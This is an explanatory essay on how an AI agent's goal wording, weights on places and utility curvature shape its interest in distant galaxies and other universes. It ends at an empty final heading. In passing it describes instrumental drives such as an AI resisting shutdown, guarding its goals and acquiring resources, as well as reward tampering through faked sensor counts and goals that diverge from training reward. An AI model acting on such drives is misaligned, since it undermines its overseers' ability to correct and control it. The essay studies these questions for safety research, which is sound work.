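# How an AI agent's goals determine whether it cares about distant resources and other universes

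## Goals, resources and the places an AI could affect

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its actions according to how well they serve a goal. Since the early 2000s, a small group of philosophers and computer scientists has tried to work out what such an agent would do if it became far more capable than any human. Some of that work is about places beyond the agent's surroundings, since it might send probes to other stars, run simulated worlds, or come to believe that other universes exist. The standard example, which is deliberately silly, is a machine whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Would that machine care about a galaxy it has never visited, a universe it could create, or a universe it can never affect?

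An AI agent can care about a distant place in two ways. It could want something to be true there, such as a faraway galaxy being full of paperclips, or it could want the place's resources, such as the galaxy's iron. These interests can lead to different behavior, just as a conservationist and a mining company would treat the same mountain differently. Which kind of interest an AI would have depends on its goal, so the first question is what it means for a machine to have a goal.

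### Utility functions and final goals

The usual way to write down a goal is as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will bring about, so it works with averages. For each action *a* it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

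EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips. One action yields 50 paperclips for sure. Another has a 10% chance of yielding 1,000 and otherwise yields none. The expected utilities are 50 and 100, so the agent chooses the second action. Saying that the agent "wants" paperclips means only that it chooses this way, whether or not it feels anything about them.

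In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) uses a theorem from economics to argue that an AI would work this way. According to the theorem, an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, using up time and fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro expects that an AI able to rewrite itself will find and remove such flaws.

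That expectation may be too strong. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) discusses a related argument about agents whose probabilities do not add up and who will therefore accept a set of bets that is bound to lose. An agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit this, or that refuses to bet, loses little by staying slightly incoherent, and it avoids the effort of correcting its probabilities. Very capable AI also may not be an agent at all. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report Eric Drexler's view that a collection of AI tools could automate AI research and reach superhuman ability without any part of it planning towards a goal. They also report the worry that people would have strong incentives to turn such tools into agents anyway. The utility function is therefore best treated as an idealisation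 that fits some possible AIs closely and others hardly at all.

Small differences in the wording of a utility function can change what an agent pursues. Omohundro imagines a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its utility function scores the count, its best plan is to keep increasing the number without playing chess. If its utility function scores games won in the world, tampering with the count achieves nothing. The two robots might look identical for years, even though the first robot's goal concerns only its own memory.

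A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps a final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia about making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, illustrates this with air travel. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they are especially fond of buying tickets. A passenger would have no interest in a ticket to a city they had no reason to visit. An agent could want a distant galaxy for its own sake, as the passenger wants to reach the destination, or only because the galaxy helps with another goal, as the ticket does.

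### Why intelligence does not settle the answer

One could try to predict what an AI would care about from its intelligence alone, without examining its goals. On this view, a superintelligence would understand astronomy better than people do and might conclude that what happens in other galaxies matters as much as what happens nearby. Or it might decide that making paperclips is pointless and pursue a better goal.

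Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. A brilliant agent could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself would probably not stay intelligent for long.

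The thesis depends a good deal on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Someone might object that moral truths exist and that any fully rational being who grasped them would act on them. Bostrom replies that the thesis could stand even if this were so, because a system might be a superb planner and still lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. He borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit the example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, an agent could want paperclips within ten light years of the Sun and be indifferent to everything else. The boundary is arbitrary, but it would not make the agent any worse at astronomy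 or at making paperclips inside it.

Many human ethical theories set no boundary on how far moral concern extends. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* argues that suffering is bad for the one who suffers wherever it happens, even in worlds so remote that no information from them could ever reach us. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could follow every step of this argument and agree that people find it persuasive, yet have no motive to act on it.

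The thesis is a conceptual claim about which agents are possible. It does not predict which goals engineers will produce, and Bostrom says it does not mean that giving an AI a chosen goal is easy. It implies that we cannot infer an agent's attitude to other galaxies from its intelligence alone. He suggests other ways to predict an agent's behaviour. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it began as a detailed copy of a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. And some subgoals may be useful to so many final goals that we can predict them while knowing almost nothing about what the agent ultimately wants.

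### Paperclips and instrumental convergence

Bostrom (2003) introduced the paperclip machine to the academic literature in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. To show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives, he imagined well-meaning programmers mistakenly giving a superintelligence an obviously unwise goal, making paperclips. It would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, so the example involved places far from Earth from the beginning. It is less clear who thought of the example first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, described something very similar on a mailing list in March 2003 and has said that as far as he knows the idea was his.

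A paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Writers have worded this goal differently. In 2003 the machine's goal was to *manufacture* as many paperclips as possible. By 2012 Bostrom had it maximising the number of paperclips in its future light cone, which is roughly the part of the universe it could ever affect. *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry that Yudkowsky edited with others, gives the most exact version, in which utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip that lasts a thousand seconds is then worth as much as a thousand that last one second each. Nobody seems to have meant much by these variations, since they make no difference in a story about the fate of the Earth. But they may matter a lot in deciding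 whether paperclips in places the machine can never reach count towards its goal.

Omohundro made the general argument behind the story in *The Basic AI Drives*, posted online in November 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008. He claimed that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His Memphis lecture applied the claim to the chess robot. The robot will resist being switched off, because it could then win no more games. It will try to improve its own software, and it will guard its utility function against changes, because a future version with other goals would play less chess. It will also try to get space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), because having more of them helps achieve nearly every goal.

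Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People do not have a drive to file their tax returns, for example, although most of them have good reasons to file. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The last matters most for the question of distant places.

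Arbital makes "a wide range of final goals" more exact by considering every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could work as a utility function for an agent with realistic computing power. A feature is convergent if at least 90% of the best available plans for these utility functions seem to share it. Arbital describes the 90% threshold as arbitrary. Nobody has carried out the count, so the test comes down to an informed guess. In practice, people consider a few very different agents. Making paperclips or diamonds takes matter and energy. An agent that wants only to keep one button pressed for as long as possible could use matter and energy to build a fortress around the button and store power for repairs. An agent that wants a happy civilisation spread across many galaxies could use a little more of both to make it slightly larger and longer-lived.

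This is good evidence that resources are useful for many goals, but weaker evidence about what any particular agent will do. A convergent strategy has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but the traveller won't buy it if someone else is selling one for $400. The thesis also describes only the usual case. Everitt and colleagues mention one kind of exception, which arises when other agents respond to an agent's goals. The agent may then gain by changing its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will be more willing to deal with it. Later writers have built a formal model of agents that take resources from places they do not value, and critics have questioned how far the thesis holds for agents with modest goals.

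### Light cones and other universes

Physics limits where the agents in these examples can get resources, because nothing travels faster than light. A signal that leaves Earth today will take a little over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and millions of years to reach the nearest large galaxy. On a diagram with space running across and time running upwards, the events that an action here and now could influence fill a cone that widens towards the top. Physicists call this the future light cone.

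An agent's future light cone, the region it can affect, will never include everything. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent now will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The agent could still observe many of these galaxies in detail, using light that left them long ago, but it could never affect them. For the agent's decisions, they belong in the same category as universes it can't reach, even though they lie in ordinary space.

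An agent might also create a place. The simplest example is a simulated world, which runs on computers and uses hardware and energy in our universe. A more speculative example is a laboratory universe. Some physicists have considered whether an extreme concentration of energy could start a new region of expanding space that then separates from ours, but nobody knows whether any technology could do this. Both kinds of place are created domains. A "domain" is any place an agent might value or use, whether a region of space, a simulation or a whole universe.

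There may also be universes that no agent here could reach or make. Scientists have several unrelated reasons for taking them seriously, and the reasons vary a lot in strength. The least exotic is that space may be infinite. Measurements show that space on the largest scales is flat, or very close to it, and the simplest flat space is infinite. If matter fills an infinite space in roughly the way it fills the part we can see, every arrangement of matter that is possible here probably occurs again somewhere else, including near-copies of the Earth. But the same measurements also fit a space that is enormous but finite. Another reason is cosmic inflation, a theory on which the very early universe expanded extremely fast. In many versions, the fast expansion stops in some regions and continues elsewhere, which produces an endless supply of separate "bubbles", perhaps with different physical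 constants. Many cosmologists accept that some kind of inflation took place, but the endless bubbles are a further claim that no observation has confirmed.

Quantum mechanics provides a different argument for other universes. Its equations describe particles as being in several states at once, but a measurement shows only one. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed taking the equations literally. In this view, now called the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Rival interpretations predict the same results for every experiment performed so far, so the choice between them is largely philosophical. The cosmologist Max Tegmark makes the most sweeping proposal, that every consistent mathematical structure exists physically and our universe is one of them. It is hard to say what observation would count strongly against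 this.

None of these multiverses is an established fact. Caspar Oesterheld writes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that, according to modern physics, we probably live in a large universe or multiverse. The claim is easier to defend for a large universe than for a multiverse. An agent that maximises expected utility would still take other universes into account if its goal counted what happens in them. If it gave one of these theories a one-in-ten chance of being true, it would give those universes a tenth of their full weight.

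### Two routes to an interest in a place

An agent can care about any of these places for either of two reasons. It may value outcomes there, so that what happens there directly raises or lowers its utility. Or it may want resources from there to use for outcomes elsewhere. The same agent can have both motives, and they can conflict. Arbital gives the example of an oak tree that is precious to its owner, who will not cut it down for timber even though doing so would serve most other goals a person might have had. Similarly, an agent might leave a distant galaxy untouched if it valued the galaxy as it is, but would take it apart if it valued only the matter.

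Two routes and three kinds of place give six questions.

| Kind of place | Valuing outcomes there | Wanting resources from there |
|---|---|---|
| Distant parts of our universe | Does the goal count what happens in a galaxy the agent has never visited? | Can the agent put that galaxy's matter and energy to use, at a cost worth paying? |
| Created domains (simulated worlds, laboratory universes) | Does a paperclip in a simulation, or in a universe the agent made, count as a paperclip? | Can a created domain give back more than the agent spent on making it? |
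| Universes that cannot be reached | Does the goal count events that the agent can neither influence nor observe? | Can an agent gain anything from a place with which it can exchange no signals? |

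## Which places a goal counts

The instruction "maximise paperclips" does not specify where the paperclips have to be. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that rewrites its own goals so that others will trust it. The paper introduces the machine as caring only about the number of paperclips "in the universe", and in the same sentence explains that its utility increases with the total number "in existence". If our universe is the only one, these phrases describe the same paperclips. But a paperclip in another universe would be in existence without being in ours, and it is unclear whether it would count towards the machine's utility.

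The journal *Philosophies* published a revised version that December. In it, Miller and colleagues have the programmers instruct the machine to *create* as many paperclips as possible, although its utility still depends on the number in existence. They then give the number of paperclips in the universe as an example of a utility function, and say that such a function fully specifies what an agent cares about. The ambiguity doesn't harm their argument, which is about powerful machines bargaining with one another, but it matters a lot for an agent's attitude to other universes.

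### Four ways to count paperclips

At least four utility functions fit the phrase. In the formulas, N(*d*) measures the paperclips in a domain *d*. As in Yudkowsky's wording, a paperclip adds more to N(*d*) the longer it lasts, so destroying one lowers N(*d*). The symbol Σ means a sum over every domain that exists.

- The agent counts all paperclips anywhere: U = Σ N(*d*).
- The agent counts the paperclips in this universe: U = N(*this universe*).
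- The agent counts the paperclips it causes: U = Σ N(*d*) given what it does, minus Σ N(*d*) if it had done nothing.
- The agent counts the paperclips its sensors report: U = R, where R is the total number in the reports.

| What the agent counts | A distant galaxy it can reach | A universe it creates | A universe it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips anywhere | Every paperclip there counts | Every paperclip there counts | Every paperclip there counts, but the agent cannot add any |
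| Paperclips in this universe | Every paperclip there counts | They count only if the new universe is part of this one | None count |
| Paperclips it causes | Only those that would not have existed otherwise | They all count, because the agent caused the universe | None count |
| Paperclips its sensors report | Only those whose reports get back to the sensors | They count only if reports can get out | None count |

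The agent that counts what it causes sounds more self-centred than the agent that counts everything, but the two would usually make the same choices. The number of paperclips that would have existed if the agent had done nothing is the same whichever action it takes. Subtracting the same number from every option leaves their order unchanged. Either agent would put out a fire in somebody else's paperclip warehouse, for example. (They could come apart if the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents do in places it cannot affect.)

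"Causes" could also mean "makes in its own factories", which would change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent reaches a galaxy where another civilisation has already made many paperclips. It would leave them alone if it counts all paperclips, but melt them down for the steel if it counts only those it made itself.

The goal of the agent that counts sensor reports is narrower than it may seem. A report from a probe sent to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, would take at least five million years to arrive. The agent could get the same report much sooner by feeding false signals to its own sensors, as Omohundro's chess robot could raise its count of wins without playing. Miller and colleagues argue in their preprint that if a machine tampers with its own progress meter this way, its designers were wrong about its goal.

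Yudkowsky's wording of the paperclip goal counts paperclips over the lifetime of "the universe", which leaves open how much "the universe" includes. The wiki entry he links to has the machine maximise the number of paperclips "in its collection". A machine with that goal might earn money to buy paperclips, but it would not value a galaxy full of paperclips that belonged to someone else.

### Weights on places

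Many of these goals are special cases of one formula:

U = Σ *w*(*d*) × V(*d*)

V(*d*) is the value of what happens in a domain, such as the number of paperclips in it, and *w*(*d*) is the weight the agent gives that domain. The agent that counts all paperclips gives every domain a weight of 1. The agent that counts only this universe gives it a weight of 1 and every other universe a weight of 0. The reach of a goal is the set of domains whose state changes the agent's utility, which in this formula are the domains with nonzero weights.

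An agent could weight places by their fixed location or by their position relative to itself. "Paperclips within ten light years of the Sun" is a place-bound goal, while "paperclips within ten light years of me" is self-referring. An agent that never leaves the solar system would behave much the same with either goal. The difference matters if it sends a copy of itself to a star a thousand light years away. With the place-bound goal, the copy still wants paperclips near the Sun and will ship metal home if the journey is worthwhile. With the self-referring goal, the copy wants paperclips near its new location, and it and the original might fight over the same metal. Similarly, "this universe" could mean one particular universe or whichever universe the agent happens to be in.

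Weights can also fall gradually with time or distance. Suppose an agent values a paperclip 1% less for each year it has to wait. A paperclip in Andromeda, at least 2.5 million years away, would have a weight of 0.99 to the power of 2.5 million, which is a decimal point followed by more than 10,000 zeros. Turning all of Andromeda into paperclips would be worth far less to the agent than making one paperclip today. For an Andromeda paperclip to keep even half its value, the discount would have to be about 0.00003% a year. An ordinary-looking discount rate therefore has almost the same effect as ignoring everything far away. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) contrasts a goal with no limits, paperclips across all time and space, with the goal of making three to five paperclips before 5 pm today.

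Discounting by distance or time doesn't clearly determine how much a separate universe counts. That universe may have no defined distance from ours and no shared timeline for saying how many years from now an event there happens. A designer who relied on a discount to keep an AI's concerns local would have to decide separately how much weight to give other universes.

If space is infinite and near-copies of the Earth recur without end, the number of paperclips is already infinite, so making another trillion does not increase the total. The agent could give places weights that shrink quickly enough to keep the weighted sum finite, but there are endless ways to do this, and they favour different places. It could instead compare its options only by the paperclips that each would add or remove, which works as long as its actions affect a finite number of them.

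The formula also assumes that the value of a paperclip in one place does not depend on what exists in another. Some goals break this assumption. An agent might only want at least one paperclip to exist somewhere, or might care less about each additional paperclip as the total grows.

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* defines a class of *universe-wide* values. If someone with these values could have a sufficiently large impact outside our light cone, the value of their different actions "would be dominated by the impact that those actions had outside our lightcone".

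Having universe-wide values requires more than caring about what happens outside our light cone. One agent might give paperclips outside the light cone one millionth of the weight of paperclips inside it. If it could affect a trillion outside paperclips, they would count as much as a million nearby ones, and larger numbers would dominate any choice, so its values are universe-wide despite the tiny weight. A second agent might give outside paperclips full weight, but only until they have added as much utility as ten nearby ones, after which more of them add nothing. This agent also cares about what happens outside the light cone, but its values are not universe-wide, because no impact there could dominate its choices if enough were at stake nearby.

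Finnveden thinks that caring about a spatially large universe is enough to make an agent's values universe-wide, even without a multiverse. Parts of our own space lie outside our light cone, so an agent that cares only about "this universe" could qualify if it means all of that space. Values are local if they cover only a particular place, group or universe. The two categories overlap a little, because a goal can exclude other universes and still cover an enormous region that nobody here can affect. A person can also have both universe-wide and local values, and Finnveden considers this the more realistic picture of most people. He warns that AIs might not have universe-wide values by default.

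### Caring about a place and being able to affect it

Finnveden's definition asks what an agent would do *if* it could have a large impact outside the light cone. It may not be able to have any. Suppose an agent counts all paperclips anywhere and expects M of them to exist in a universe it cannot affect. It compares two actions, *a* and *b*. If N(*a*) and N(*b*) are the numbers of paperclips it expects here after each action, the difference in expected utility is

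[N(*a*) + M] − [N(*b*) + M] = N(*a*) − N(*b*)

M cancels out, so this agent will choose exactly as it would if it counted only the paperclips here. This is true even if it is certain that the other universe exists and it values every paperclip there.

Bostrom's version of the machine counts only the paperclips in its future light cone, which by definition contains everything the machine can physically influence. Leaving out the rest of existence therefore doesn't change its behavior, as long as its only influence is causal.

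The M cancels only because the agent adds up paperclips. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist somewhere would have nothing left to do if it became convinced that some unreachable universe contained one. Caring about unreachable places can also affect an agent's behaviour if it thinks its choices are non-causally connected with what happens there, as ECL proposes.

An agent can also affect places that it will later lose contact with. In the essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky imagines launching a spaceship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster, a huge group of galaxies. By the time the passengers arrive and found a colony, the expansion of the universe will have carried them too far away to send a message back. Would it be worth launching the ship for the sake of the people who will live there? An agent that counts all paperclips would send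 such a ship if it carried a paperclip factory, but an agent that counts sensor reports would gain nothing from the factory's output.

A common argument is that caring about a place does not depend on hearing from it, because people care what happens to a spaceship after it passes beyond contact. This is a reply to the objection that nothing would make a paperclip maximiser care about paperclips in some hypothetical other reality when it has plenty to do in its own.

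Someone could object to the reply that the ship might as well not exist once it is out of contact. Yudkowsky discusses a simpler case, a photon that someone fires into empty space and can never catch up with. The laws of physics that we have tested imply that it keeps going. Someone who believes that it vanishes has to add a new law that makes it vanish. A reader commented that there was no point in arguing with a person who believed the universe stopped at the edge of their light cone, because that person would have all the same experiences as anyone else. Even with the same experiences, though, that person might disagree with others about whether to pay for the spaceship. Another reader imagined a box that tortures someone for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence. The reader thought the torture was very bad even though nobody outside could ever observe it.

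The spaceship is a good answer to the claim that caring about unobservable things is incoherent, but it is a weaker answer about other universes. Whoever launches the ship decides whether the colony will exist, and nobody makes such a decision about a universe they can't reach. The evidence also differs. Yudkowsky distinguishes invisible things that follow from well-tested laws from those we would have to add to the laws. Galaxies just beyond the limit of contact are in the first group, like the photon. A hidden reality where somebody is simulating our universe is in the second. The bubble universes of inflation fall somewhere between, because they follow from theories that observation has only partly supported. An agent that maximises expected utility would give less weight to the doubtful cases.

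People's concern for the colonists comes from a concern for other people that they had before anyone thought of the ship. A paperclip maximiser's goal might include no earlier concern that could extend to other universes in the same way. Its designers could settle the question by writing "all universes" into the goal. Otherwise, the answer may depend on how the agent reinterprets its goal as it learns more about the world, or on what its training happened to produce.

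### When "the universe" turns out to be one of many

Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise paperclips in the universe, and its model of the world contains only one universe. Later it concludes that there are many. "The universe" no longer has a clear meaning in its goal, and the agent has to choose a meaning before it can compare plans that affect more than one universe.

An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how it works. If an agent's goal is defined in terms of one ontology and the agent then adopts another, the goal may no longer be well defined. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model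 in which atoms are not fundamental, or do not appear at all, it may be unable to tell which states of the world have the temperature it wants.

His proposed solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. For each new state *s*, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state *o*. The agent can then calculate a utility for the new state:

U(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U(*o*)

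The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model approximate the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about what the agent's sensors will show. He measures disagreement with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and looks for the maps that minimize it.

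He tried this on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five positions. The program's best result in ten runs matched the new right-hand end with the old one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

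De Blanc did not try the method on a multiverse, but it would probably limit the goal to this universe. It favours maps that preserve the agent's sensor readings and the effects of its actions, and unreachable universes affect neither. A designer who had wanted as many paperclips as possible in existence would consider this wrong. The old model could not have shown which goal the designer meant, because when there is only one universe, "in the universe" and "in existence" cover the same paperclips.

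People react to similar discoveries in different ways. In 1900 many astronomers thought the Milky Way was the whole universe. Someone who wished for happiness throughout the universe would probably have extended the wish to other galaxies after learning about them. But a runner who wants to be the fastest person in the world probably wouldn't mind if there were faster runners on other planets.

If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, "this universe" may not refer to a single thing, because the universe keeps dividing into branches. An agent could add up the paperclips in all the branches, weighting each branch by the probability that ordinary quantum theory gives to its outcome. The sum would equal the expected number of paperclips the agent was already calculating, so its behaviour would stay the same. A different weighting might change its behaviour a great deal.

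A goal about sensor reports avoids the crisis, because the possible sequences of sensor readings stay the same however much the agent's model changes. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, which maximises the values arriving in its reward channel. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes that the agent might manipulate. He calls his own method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. It also needs an explicit utility function for the old model, which engineers who train an AI by example don't have.

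### What training leaves open

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a common way of training by example. A designer collects pairs of partial trajectories (records of what happened over a limited number of steps) and a choice between the two in each pair. A neural network learns to predict which record a person would choose. The designer then uses the network to infer a proxy reward, which approximates what people want, and the agent learns to maximise it.

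Suppose people compare two records of an agent, one where it makes twelve paperclips and one where it makes nine, and choose the twelve. That choice fits equally well with a goal that counts all paperclips anywhere, only those in this universe, only those the agent causes, or only those its sensors report. Thousands more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish between these goals.

Better comparisons could rule out some of these goals. If the trainers gave the agent a chance to fake its paperclip count and penalised it for doing so, they would have some evidence against the goal of high sensor readings, at least if they could catch every attempt. They could not test its attitude to Andromeda in the same way, because no training run lasts millions of years. For an unreachable universe, no test would work even in principle, because the paperclips there add the same amount to the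 score of both records, whatever weight the agent gives them, and that amount cancels just as M did.

AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several hypotheses about what goals training would give Agent-3, an imagined future AI. Agent-3 might want a high score on whatever metric the trainers used, or it might acquire goals that went along with reward during training but diverge from it in new settings. An AI that wants a high score may care about little beyond the process that produces the score, while an AI with a goal of the second kind, such as making paperclips, could weight distant places in almost any way.

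When the training data fit several goals, other factors may influence which one an AI learns. "Paperclips" is a simpler goal than "paperclips in this universe", which needs a boundary and a way to identify the universe. That is a reason to expect the AI to count paperclips everywhere. But an agent that has only dealt with local paperclips may have learned a goal that depends on local details, such as the output of a particular factory, and may have no settled way to apply it elsewhere. Neither argument seems strong enough to support a confident prediction.

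Current language models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, including opinions about distant galaxies and other universes. Developers could train a model on questions about such places and reward the answers they prefer, which would give the training data at least some bearing on the subject. But a model could learn to give those answers without acting on the values they express, and it will never face most of the choices that the questions describe.

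An AI's later behaviour might reveal a little more. If it sent probes to other galaxies, that would be some evidence that it cared what happened there, although it might only want the raw materials.

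## How much a goal gains from more resources

The more a distant galaxy's raw materials would add to an agent's utility, the harder the agent would work to get them. A paperclip maximiser can always use more steel. A machine that wants only ten paperclips needs few resources, although it might use more to make sure it had counted correctly. Many possible agents fall between these two. They always gain something from more resources, but each addition is worth less than the one before.

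### Three shapes of utility

Let R be the resources an agent controls, measured in galaxies.

- Linear utility is U = R. Every galaxy adds as much as the last one did.
- Diminishing utility can take the form U = log R. Each doubling adds the same amount, so going from one galaxy to two is worth as much as going from a million to two million.
- Bounded utility can take the form U = R/(R + k). Utility climbs towards a ceiling of 1 without reaching it, and an agent with k galaxies is halfway there.

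Both of the curved formulas have diminishing returns, but the logarithm eventually passes any number you choose, while R/(R + k) never passes 1.

Suppose an agent can have one galaxy for certain or take a gamble that yields a billion galaxies with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. The linear agent values the sure galaxy at 1 and the gamble at *p* × 1,000,000,000, so it gambles whenever *p* exceeds one in a billion. The bounded agent with k = 1 values the sure galaxy at 1/2 and a billion galaxies at almost exactly 1. The gamble is therefore worth about *p* to this agent, which takes the sure galaxy unless *p* exceeds about one half.

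An agent with U = log R would refuse any gamble that might leave it with nothing, however good the odds, because the log of zero is minus infinity. Using log(1 + R) instead, as if the agent already owned one galaxy, avoids this. The sure offer is then worth 0.69 and a billion galaxies are worth 20.7, so the agent gambles when *p* exceeds about one in thirty.

| Utility | Gambles on a billion galaxies if *p* exceeds | Gambles on an unlimited prize if *p* exceeds |
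|---|---|---|
| R | one in a billion | zero |
| log(1 + R) | about one in thirty | zero |
| R/(R + k), k = 1 galaxy | about one half | one half |
| R/(R + k), k = a billion galaxies | about two in a billion | about one in a billion |

The last column shows why a ceiling matters. A large enough prize will tempt the logarithmic agent at any odds, though at *p* = 1% it would have to be about 10³⁰ galaxies, far more than anyone could reach. No prize will tempt the bounded agent with k = 1 at those odds. The last row shows that a ceiling isn't sufficient by itself, because an agent whose utility levels off only after billions of galaxies will choose almost like a linear one.

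Very high ceilings can also lead to strange behaviour. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagines an AI that wants up to *n* copies of a particular genome. If *n* is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of the whole, because a trillionth already holds enough copies. If *n* is about as many copies as the universe could hold, it prefers the 10% chance. If *n* is far larger, the AI may bet everything on known physics being wrong, because a 10⁻²⁰ chance of discovering a way to make 10²⁰⁰ copies outweighs anything it could do with ordinary matter. Salamon suspects that such an AI might be fairly cautious about ordinary resources, since owning twice as much of the universe would not let it do twice as much useful physics.

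These formulas describe how utility depends on resources, which can differ from how it depends on the thing the agent wants. If every galaxy yields the same number of paperclips, an agent with linear utility in paperclips also has linear utility in galaxies. But if the agent counts only paperclips within ten light years of the Sun, the billionth galaxy would add almost nothing, because only a limited number of paperclips fit in that region. This is true even though the agent values every paperclip within that distance equally. A goal with a short reach can therefore produce bounded utility in resources even when utility is linear in the thing the agent wants.

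### When the total includes other universes

A long reach can have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of all the paperclips that exist anywhere, and that places it cannot affect hold a total of T. If it adds *x* of its own and *x* is tiny compared with T, then

log(T + *x*) ≈ log T + *x*/T

The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The second is proportional to *x*, so the agent ranks its options as a linear agent would. If other universes hold 10¹⁵ galaxies' worth of paperclips, one more galaxy adds about 10⁻¹⁵ to its utility and a billion more add about 10⁻⁶, which is a billion times as much. The agent therefore gambles whenever *p* exceeds about one in a billion. If it counted only its own galaxies, it would gamble only when *p* exceeded one in thirty.

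If a goal just adds up paperclips, the ones in unreachable places cancel out of every decision, but here they determine which part of the curve the agent is on. If the agent can affect only a small enough piece of a smooth curve, that piece is nearly straight. When T is enormous, an agent with the bounded utility R/(R + k) over the grand total is so close to its ceiling that the remaining slope is almost constant, so it too will take the billion-to-one gamble. An agent with a bounded utility function can therefore still take extreme risks with galaxies.

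However, the agent would be reckless with very small amounts of utility. If it also cares a little about something else, such as keeping a promise, that could easily outweigh a gain of 10⁻⁶. The near-linear behaviour shows up when the agent compares one paperclip plan with another.

The agent also has to be extremely confident that the other paperclips exist. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance to there being no paperclips elsewhere and a 90% chance to there being 10¹⁵ galaxies' worth. A galaxy adds 0.69 to its utility in the first case and 10⁻¹⁵ in the second, so its choice depends almost entirely on the first case, and it again requires odds of about one in thirty. Even if it assigns only a one-in-ten-billion chance to there being none elsewhere, it will refuse the gamble unless *p* exceeds about one in 14,000. The evidence for other universes is nowhere near that strong, so an agent with this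 goal would probably be more cautious than the approximation suggests.

Exponential utility, U = 1 − e^(−αR), behaves differently. If the total is T + *x*, then

U = 1 − e^(−αT) × e^(−α*x*)

The factor containing T multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number, so their ranking doesn't change. An exponential agent is therefore equally cautious whether it thinks it is alone or in a vast multiverse, as long as its choices give it no evidence about T.

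The agent would also stay cautious if the curve applied only to what it adds itself, or only to its own universe, because the formula would then not include T. An example is the goal of personally doing a reasonable amount of good, as opposed to wanting the world as a whole to contain a reasonable amount of good.

Some ethical views apply diminishing returns to each kind of thing separately. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed his "saturation view", which holds that copies of the same type of life add less and less value, so the best future contains many different lives. If such a view also counted lives in places we can't reach, and space were infinite and contained near-copies of everyone, even very unusual lives here might add almost no value.

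### Making deals with a cautious AI

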